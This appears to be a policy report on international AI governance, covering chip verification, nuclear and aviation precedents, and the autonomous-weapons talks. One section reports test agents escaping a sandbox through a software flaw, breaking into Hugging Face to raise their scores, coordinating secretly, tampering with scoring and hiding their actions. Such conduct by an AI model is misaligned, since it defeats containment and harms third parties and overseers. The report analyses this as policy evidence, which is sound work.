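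Timing a chip's replies could help to verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip must be nearby. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracts it can make a different device reply instead.

### Checking what known chips are doing

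Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, check their identities and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. But a chip looks the same whatever it computes, so inspectors need another way to tell permitted work from a banned training run.

Under one proposal, a developer training a model regularly saves copies of its weights and records the data used between them. Inspectors choose one interval and repeat the training from the saved copy at its start to check whether they get the next copy. They then compare the chip time that the verified work required with the total available at the site. If almost none is left over, the site had too little for a secret training run.

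The accounts would have to be very accurate. After two years of threefold annual gains, the banned run would take only a ninth of the capacity of a site with 32,000 chips, so a gap of 11% in the accounts could hide it. At a site ten times as large, a gap of about 1% would be enough. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

Repeating the calculation also requires a computer that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart think creating one could take years of collaboration, because any company in the supply chain might have built a hidden flaw into the chips.

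Hardware could do part of the accounting. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia meant these counters for debugging, and they offer little protection against a government that wants to falsify them. A stronger design places a separate processor beside the chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone opens it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. Some of these could be added to existing chips.

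Inspectors could also limit a site's connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. However, developers are learning to train over slow links. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

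These devices reveal nothing about chips that inspectors don't know exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but explicitly leaves undeclared compute to other methods.

### Asking the people involved

A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best ones unnoticed.

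Scher also suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010.

Relying on people to expose violations has some historical support. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and defectors revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, though the first of them left after it had been running for sixteen years. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes nearly ready to use, but find it unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know the secret.

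### Openness and secrecy

Greater access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors could read a developer's code and watch it run, they would need much less special hardware. But they would also see commercial secrets and perhaps have a chance to steal the model. Governments have similar worries about military data centres, and Barnett warns that they may refuse to let inspectors track the chips there. A register of chip locations could also be used as a list of targets. Soviet officials had a similar fear about nuclear inspections in 1946.

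Much of the hardware research aims to reduce this conflict by letting inspectors learn whether a rule was kept without seeing anything else. For example, a chip can run an agreed test in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and release only the result. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only possible violations.

Both methods require trust in whoever built the tool. Ansari reports that researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's sealed areas, and that Nvidia's did not yet work across the many chips a large training run uses. Chinese officials would have particular reason to doubt a sealed area designed by an American company. Hatz reviews a study by Ding that points to a similar problem in nuclear safety. Countries needed more trust to share the more complex safety technologies, because sharing them could expose sensitive information.

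### Work that needs few chips

Even perfect control of large training runs would not control the use of models that have already been trained. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If such a model were dangerous, inspectors would have to watch small clusters everywhere, so he argues for preventing its creation. The alternative is to keep the weights in a handful of guarded buildings and monitor those. Scher and Thiergart warn that it could take many years to be able to protect weights from the most capable state hackers.

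Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Ansari describes several ways around a compute limit, including training a model to just below the limit and then refining it, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, and giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

The draft treaty against superintelligence tries to cover such cases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban initial training above 10²⁴ operations and further training above 10²³. Under the example's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 MW, too small for satellites to identify even today. The treaty would therefore depend on tracking chips, and it would monitor clusters as small as about 16 H100s.

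Small research teams are even harder to find. Scher reports a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Yet such research produces the efficiency gains that make compute limits obsolete.

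Scher therefore lists 28 measures for enforcing limits on research itself, including resident auditors at AI companies and searches at short notice. He is somewhat optimistic because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. He also thinks making the research illegal would deter most people. He guesses that the total research effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

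### How nuclear safeguards compare

| Point of comparison | Nuclear safeguards | Checks on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and their running time |
| Amount that matters | Fixed, at 8 kg for plutonium | Shrinks as training improves |
| Bottleneck in supply | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | A few advanced chip factories |
| Traces of secret work | Microscopic particles of uranium | Heat and power use, at large sites only |
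| Time to detect cheating | About a month to a year | Less than 90 days in the example |
| Result of one success | Material for a limited number of bombs | A model that anyone holding it can copy |

The shrinking amount is probably the most damaging difference. The IAEA can use the same measure of a dangerous loss every year, while an AI inspectorate would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The time limit is also demanding, because an inspector who visited a site every three months could arrive after the run had finished and someone had moved the weights elsewhere.

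AI inspectors would have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. Plutonium stays usable for a very long time, while chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. If inspectors kept new chips out of secret sites, a hidden stock would slowly lose its value, although efficiency gains would let the same chips do more. A state would also find it extremely hard to build an advanced chip factory in secret.

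Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the same standard as the IAEA's seals, which are meant to reveal tampering, not to make it impossible. This is a more realistic goal, but the approach works only if inspectors return soon enough to find the broken seal.

### What is ready and what remains in dispute

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and introduce if governments were as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had low confidence in most of these figures. Ansari rated the technology itself in April 2026.

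| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Available immediately | Ready |
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | Needs engineering work |
| Human sources, including interviews and whistleblowers | Under 1 year | Not rated |
| Checking a chip's location by response time | 2–4 years | Needs engineering work |
| Sealed areas on chips | 1–4 years | Needs research |
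| Separate monitoring processor beside the chip | 2–5 years | Needs research |

Ansari made these ratings seventeen months after the first set of estimates, and the methods that would best protect secrets still needed research. The estimates could still be right, because they assumed an effort that governments never made. Meters built into new chips could take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the chips are in use, which is five and a half years at the fastest. With threefold yearly gains, the run in the example would by then need fewer than 80 chips.

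Researchers disagree about how much of this can be solved. Baker and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on hardware and three on people. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and the claim covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known chips and track new ones, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Barnett is more worried about what happens as fewer chips are needed, and considers progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. He favours early restrictions, and Scher was lead author on the draft treaty, so neither is a disinterested judge of how urgent the matter is. None of these studies tested a complete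 inspection system against a government trying to cheat.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, thinks inspection would be valuable but doubts that states would comply forever. In his view, an agreement needs only to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. Even 10 years would be very demanding for a system based on counting chips, because if efficiency kept tripling every year, the banned run in the example would fit on a single chip by then.

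## How AI differs from what earlier institutions governed

In September 2025 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the UN Security Council to govern AI as it had once governed nuclear weapons and peacekeeping, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Critics of such comparisons raise six main objections besides the difficulty of inspecting software. Other critics oppose a central body for AI whether or not the comparisons are valid.

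### A general-purpose technology

A treaty on nuclear weapons restricts little outside a country's armed forces, but a rule on AI could affect almost every industry, because people use AI to write software, read X-rays and answer customers' complaints. Hatz lists Kaushik, Klyman, Piliero and Sepasspour among the writers who criticise the nuclear comparison for this reason.

The objection is hardest to answer when the same product has both harmless and harmful uses. According to Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*, a 26-year-old allegedly hacked several South Korean banks this year with a Chinese open-source tool and Claude Code, an assistant that programmers use for ordinary work. A ban on models that can find software weaknesses would also take those models away from the people who fix the weaknesses.

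Defenders of the comparison reply that nuclear technology has many uses too. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, point out that the IAEA deals with energy, medicine, agriculture and law enforcement as well as weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which was not inherent in the technology. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line lay. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

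Technologies with many uses can be governed. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, work in an industry that also makes fertiliser and medicines. Nuclear negotiators, however, could refer to a physical quantity, the enrichment of uranium. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs typically need about 90%. An AI model's weights are the same whether its user is repairing software or attacking it, so an AI institution would probably have to govern a few activities, such as training the most capable models or giving the public access to them, and leave most uses to ordinary law.

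### Private companies in the lead

When governments laid the foundations of nuclear control in the 1950s, states held most of the dangerous technology. Private companies now lead in AI, and Klyman and Piliero give this as one reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. Treaties bind governments, which may know less about the latest models than the companies do and may find it hard to stand up to them.

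In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. California and New York require such reports only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's version would have covered the incident, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying from OpenAI and others.

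The Red Cross is a less hopeful precedent for AI than its founding by private citizens suggests. The Geneva committee proposed rules for armies, which did not belong to its members. AI companies that propose rules do so for themselves and their competitors, which is closer to arms manufacturers drafting a treaty in 1864.

Aviation is a better test, because many airlines and most aircraft makers are private companies. ICAO writes standards for governments, which license and inspect the companies, so airlines don't have to sign a treaty themselves. When Thailand supervised its airlines badly, other countries restricted those airlines until the supervision improved. Vermeer similarly thinks rules for the most important technologies succeed more often when they provide for dealings between public and private bodies.

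Governments also have more power over AI companies than the objection implies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government.

The bigger difference from aviation is that most countries have no AI regulator for an international body to work with. The former OECD official writes in IPS Journal that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and that these ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. She contrasts this with the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries cooperate well because they have roughly the same job. Private leadership does not rule out an ICAO for AI, but governments would first have to create the national regulators for it to audit.

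### Speed

The UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams", according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, and now has to apply them to technologies that change faster than diplomats can agree. According to Common Dreams, António Guterres told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI was outpacing our ability to understand it, "let alone govern it".

One way to judge the problem is to compare how long earlier agreements took with how fast AI is advancing. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this length was doubling about every four months, and the AI company Anthropic gave a similar figure. In METR's own data since 2019, published in *Time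 Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length doubled more slowly, every 196 days on average. The table shows how many doublings would fit into three historical intervals at each rate.

| From | To | Years | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of Solferino, 1859 | First Geneva Convention, 1864 | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA begins work, 1957 | 12 | 36 | 22 |
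| First ozone warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | 39 | 24 |

Fifteen doublings would make the tasks about 33,000 times as long, and nine would make them about 500 times as long. Even the fastest of the three cases would therefore have been very slow compared with the pace of AI progress.

These numbers are not a forecast. There is good reason to expect the trend to break at some point, since thirty-six doublings would multiply task length by nearly 70 billion. Shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow it. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The tasks are also mostly computing work, and a model that does them well may be much less useful for other work.

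How long earlier agreements and institutions took to create depends heavily on when one starts counting. Governments signed the Geneva Convention eighteen months after the Geneva committee first met. The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Much of the delay came before governments began seriously negotiating the agreements they eventually made.

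Governments can also act much faster when a suitable institution already exists. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. By the end of September, the IAEA's members had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. This supports setting up an AI body early, even a weak one, so that governments have somewhere to negotiate when something goes wrong.

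Delay can permanently reduce what an institution can do. By the time the IAEA opened, three countries had nuclear weapons, and it was too late for the international monopoly that American planners had imagined in 1946. Backovsky and Bryson, who favour the nuclear model, agree that the world cannot wait 12 years for controls on AI.

The objection that AI changes too fast for international rules is strong against a treaty with fixed technical limits, but weaker against a body that can revise its rules, as the members of the Montreal Protocol and ICAO's council can. Governments gave those bodies this power over refrigerants and pilots' licences, but they would probably be more reluctant to let a majority vote change the limits on a technology they consider vital to their security.

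### No agreed catastrophe

Governments seldom give up freedom of action to guard against a danger they have not seen. Hatz finds that Bodini, Chesterman and Wasil all contrast today's disagreement about the risks of AI with the united response to Hiroshima.

Röhrlich thinks that, contrary to the usual account, the bombing of Hiroshima did not convince world leaders that they had to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed that stopping the spread was impossible. The ozone agreement is another counterexample, because governments signed it before scientists had firmly established what was damaging the ozone layer.

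Some people now argue that the July attack was AI's warning. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. Its one opening was an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, broke in and obtained information that raised their scores.

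CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. Agents are running copies of a model that can take many steps without human help. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated, and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises their findings. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and divided up the work. Some tried to interfere with the scoring or explored ways of hiding what they had done.

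OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described it as a wake-up call. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

Other experts see an engineering failure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the kind of safety systems found in nuclear power plants, told Booth that a sandbox connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their safety systems from the internet. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also judged the incident chiefly a human failure, according to Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn in *Don’t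 Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from management's decisions and could give the company a legal defence.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, goes further, telling the Hindustan Times in *'Primarily a PR story'* that OpenAI stresses the danger of its technology to persuade investors that the technology is powerful. The company does have that incentive. But the incident has also led to inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and the expense of those inquiries makes his explanation less convincing.

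The attack has not so far prompted an international response like those that followed Solferino and Hiroshima. Its consequences were limited, and the official inquiries that Nguyen and colleagues list are all American. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for slower development, but Big Technology found in the autumn that the frontier "remains largely unpaced". A closer parallel may be the Crimean War of the 1850s, when reports of neglected soldiers caused outrage in Britain and led to reforms there, but not to a treaty. Dunant worked with the wounded at Solferino for only a few days, according to Slim (2022), but that battle led to a treaty because he turned the shock into a proposal that governments could accept. Nobody has yet found a similar proposal for AI that both Washington and Beijing support.

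The dispute over what caused the attack matters less for international rules than it may seem. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, says that blaming the agent is a category error. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she calls for compulsory pre-release testing and incident reporting, and for liability for foreseeable harm. People who fear that AI will escape human control could support these measures too. Chernobyl was also a failure of engineering and management, and governments still responded with treaties.

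Big Technology thinks a disaster is more likely to come from people misusing AI or relying on it too much than from a runaway system. Such a disaster might be what finally moves governments to act. Big Technology describes a report that armed American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, before their commanders realised and called off the operation. Near misses can lead to agreements, as when the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped persuade Washington and Moscow to set up a direct line the following year. But the leaders of both countries had lived through that crisis for thirteen days, while the report about the ship attracted little attention.

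### Unequal power

After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, defended the decision in the essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had divided the world into a few countries entitled to nuclear weapons and a majority that were not. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues see a danger of the same division in plans for a club of advanced countries to control AI chips. Exclusion from AI could do more harm, because a country without good access might lack tools for its hospitals and businesses as well as its army.

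Countries already start from very unequal positions. The newsletter writer kolaking cites an Oxford-led study that found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, whose perspective is shaped by humanitarian work in the Global South, warns in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) that automated weapons will most harm the people least able to build or resist them. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the only speakers from the Global South were representatives of member states, according to IPS Journal. Guterres had said in Delhi that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries".

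But the leading countries can also protect their advantage without an international institution. An American rule on AI exports placed India in a "second tier" of partners until the Trump administration repealed it, as the White House adviser Michael Kratsios recalled in Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. India had no vote on that rule, whereas an international agreement would at least give such countries a place to bargain.

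Unequal agreements can still attract the weaker side. States without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it restrained their neighbours, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Poorer countries did better under the Montreal Protocol, which gave them money and extra time to comply. They had more bargaining power because growing CFC use in China and India could have undone the cuts made by rich countries.

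Poorer countries' bargaining power over AI would depend on what an agreement tried to control. If it limited only the training of frontier models, the United States and China could settle most of it between themselves. Kolaking makes this point harshly, saying that governments with almost no computing power are asking to co-sign rules for an industry they do not host. But trained models can run on a few chips almost anywhere. An agreement that also limited who could use dangerous models would need the cooperation of many more governments, which could ask for something in return.

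An agreement aimed mainly at third parties may be the easiest to reach. Hatz summarises Boudreaux's view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, says in GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* that the United States and China are apparently exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from malign actors. Such a deal would suit both powers, but other countries might resent it as Singh resented the nuclear treaty. That treaty has lasted despite the resentment, though India and Pakistan never joined and built bombs.

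### Systems that may break the rules themselves

Earlier institutions made rules for people and governments, who can weigh the consequences of breaking those rules. Bengio says that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive to reach goals that nobody intended, and that controlled tests had shown this for months before the Hugging Face attack. Reciprocity, where each side keeps the rules so that the other will too, does not restrain an AI system that has nothing to lose. A company could sign an agreement in good faith and still break it because of what its models did.

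Violations could be much harder to interpret when AI agents may have acted without orders. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed their role five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. If agents from one country broke into another country's military network, the victim might have to decide how to respond before anyone knew whether a person had ordered the attack.

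Booth reports that Anthropic disclosed a case similar to OpenAI's in April. A researcher received an email from the company's Mythos model, which is how Anthropic realised that the model had gained unauthorised access. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before, and that it was impossible to patch everything "a creative AI can do".

Dignum replies that software has no purposes apart from the goals, incentives and tests its developers chose. Khlaaf similarly blames faulty reward functions, the scoring systems developers use to steer a model's behaviour. In their view, the developer broke the rule, and the law can deal with developers.

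International institutions also have some experience governing things that nobody fully controls. The laws of war hold states responsible for their soldiers, even though soldiers sometimes disobey, and Morrow found that compliance was worse where individual soldiers had more freedom to break the rules. Smallpox is perhaps a closer parallel to AI. After the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two official collections remained. The rules applied to the people who kept the virus, so it did not matter that the virus had no intentions.

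An AI agreement could do the same by requiring developers to isolate dangerous models, monitor them and report escapes. These duties would make sense on either Bengio's account or Dignum's. But an AI model may not fear punishment as a soldier does, and unlike a virus, it may search for flaws in its containment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, told Booth that companies need stronger containment but should also prepare for even the best practices to fall short. If they do, nobody could meet a duty to contain the most capable models, and the only effective rule would be not to build or run them. There is no precedent for leading powers giving up a technology so valuable to them, so this objection is the hardest to answer from history.

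### The case against a central body

The US government opposes global AI governance on principle. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also said that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. In Delhi he had argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

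Kolaking supports the argument with the work of the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Mises held that planners without market prices cannot rationally compare different uses of scarce resources. Hayek added that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, keeps changing and is often impossible to write down, so no committee can collect it. Entrepreneurs do not need to know more than officials, because each can try something, lose little if it fails and correct the mistake. A central regulator's mistake affects everyone at once, and nobody can see what would have happened under a different rule.

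Kolaking also cites the World Health Organization's record in the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO waited weeks to declare an international emergency, and an independent panel later concluded that the global alert system was not fit for purpose. This record is a fair warning about how an AI body might treat a powerful member, but it is weaker evidence for leaving the problem to markets, which did not provide an alert system either.

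Hayek's argument works best against a body that would decide which AI systems people should build and what they should use them for. Writing a safety standard takes much less knowledge, and ICAO writes them for aviation without planning airline routes. The claim that entrepreneurs bear the losses from their own mistakes also fails when the damage falls on others. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still suffered the break-in.

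An international body can acquire expertise if governments pay for it. Backovsky and Bryson note that the IAEA has its own laboratories and can audit both public and private nuclear sites. They also credit its independent secretariat, whose head contradicted American claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Acquiring expertise would be harder for an AI agency, because it would have to compete with very rich companies for staff, and its experts' knowledge would go out of date quickly.

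Regulation could still slow useful work. If an agency took six months to approve each model, patients might wait that much longer for a treatment the model helped to discover, and few of them would know why. The people harmed by a dangerous model would be much easier to identify, so officials would have a reason to be too cautious. This is a good argument for having an agency regulate only the few most capable models, and only for specific dangers.

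Kratsios's alternative is for each country to regulate AI for its own people. But national officials face the same shortage of knowledge, and the United States already tests new models together with the companies that build them. National control can also be abrupt. In June, users around the world lost access to the two American models for 18 days, and their governments had no formal say in the decision.

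## The talks on autonomous weapons as a test of the Red Cross method

The US government has also resisted binding rules on weapons that use AI to find and attack their own targets. The talks on these weapons are the closest current test of whether an old institution's methods work on AI. The ICRC is gathering evidence of harm, working out rules with experts and pressing governments to adopt them, as it did for wounded soldiers and prisoners of war. The test covers only part of the problem, since rules on weapons would not restrict which models companies train.

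### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and it strikes when these match a stored profile. The person who activated it usually can't know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

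Such a weapon does not have to use AI. A landmine meets the definition because a footstep sets it off, and so do guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a warship. A drone whose pilot chooses the target does not meet it, even if software steers the drone there. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) describes drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine that software steers over the last stretch to the pilot's chosen target. These drones may need only a software change to choose targets too.

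### What the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what they will do. The second group probably includes weapons that keep learning after launch and some swarms. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long and over what area each weapon operates, and how many times it strikes. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would have to disable itself.

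These demands follow from how the ICRC reads existing law. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements in advance, for every strike it might carry out. That is feasible when the weapon is aimed at a warship, which remains a military target all day, but much harder when it is aimed at a soldier, who may surrender or be wounded before the weapon arrives.

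Most autonomous weapons now in use would probably satisfy these limits, because armies mainly use them against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians. But the limits would stop armies from using weapons that autonomously hunt soldiers. Generals gave up very little when they agreed in 1864 to spare the wounded, and they would give up more by accepting these limits.

The ICRC also has less evidence of harm than it had for earlier treaties. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people (Al-Monitor, 2026). UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones in Libya were programmed to attack without a link to their operators, but did not show that any drone had picked out a human target by itself.

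The ICRC therefore argues for acting before harm occurs. It cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and says full compliance was possible because no army had fielded these weapons. Both agreements are therefore weaker precedents for autonomous weapons, which armies already own and are spending heavily to improve.

### Twelve years of talks

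The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision.

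In 2023 members told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The phrase kept governments that wanted a treaty in the same talks as those that opposed one. The group's Dutch chair wrote a text and revised it during the talks. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates in a meeting transcribed by the UN. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) says the experts agreed on the elements but left their legal status open.

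Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, and later ones by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that, according to the ICRC, calls for negotiations. These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

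### Why some governments refuse

Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition to a binding treaty in 2026. India voted against the 2023 resolution and China abstained. China's position is unclear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started.

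Opponents of new rules often argue that existing law is enough if each government reviews its own new weapons. The ICRC replies that governments disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons, so it wants explicit rules.

Governments also have military reasons for refusing limits. Incoming missiles can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot, though the ICRC's proposal would still allow automatic defences against them. Jamming is a more serious difficulty, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval becomes useless when the enemy cuts its radio link, while one that can choose its own target can carry on. Autonomous weapons could also let an army fight with fewer soldiers.

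American officials have argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation. That is a good reason to distrust promises about new weapons, but it does not settle whether an autonomous weapon would kill more civilians than a tired or frightened soldier.

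Governments may also fear that rivals would cheat. Reciprocity limited the use of poison gas partly because an army knew when the enemy had used it. A drone strike looks much the same to its victims whether a person or a program chose the target, and an army could use a software update to remove the requirement for human approval. The ICRC's proposed rules do not include inspections.

Military need does not lead every government to the same position. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, yet it was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It may have expected that the protocol would let it keep the drones it relies on most, because a pilot chooses their targets.

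### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early the next morning. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, which was not enough under the consensus rule.

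The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). A binding protocol remains possible, but any member can refuse it in 2028. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

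Press accounts differed on what the conference had achieved. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press reported that they would continue discussions. The officials' statements suggest something in between. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said governments had a mandate "to elaborate within two years". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said they had agreed to start elaborating an international instrument. Diplomats often use "elaborate" for drafting a treaty, so the new mandate goes further than the old instruction to formulate elements, though governments did not promise that the result would be a treaty.

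Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement", though Nakamitsu acknowledged that it fell short of what António Guterres had wanted. In 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, had called for a finished treaty by 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. On 24 November, Spoljaric argued for human control of weapons at the UN Security Council.

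### How campaigners banned landmines

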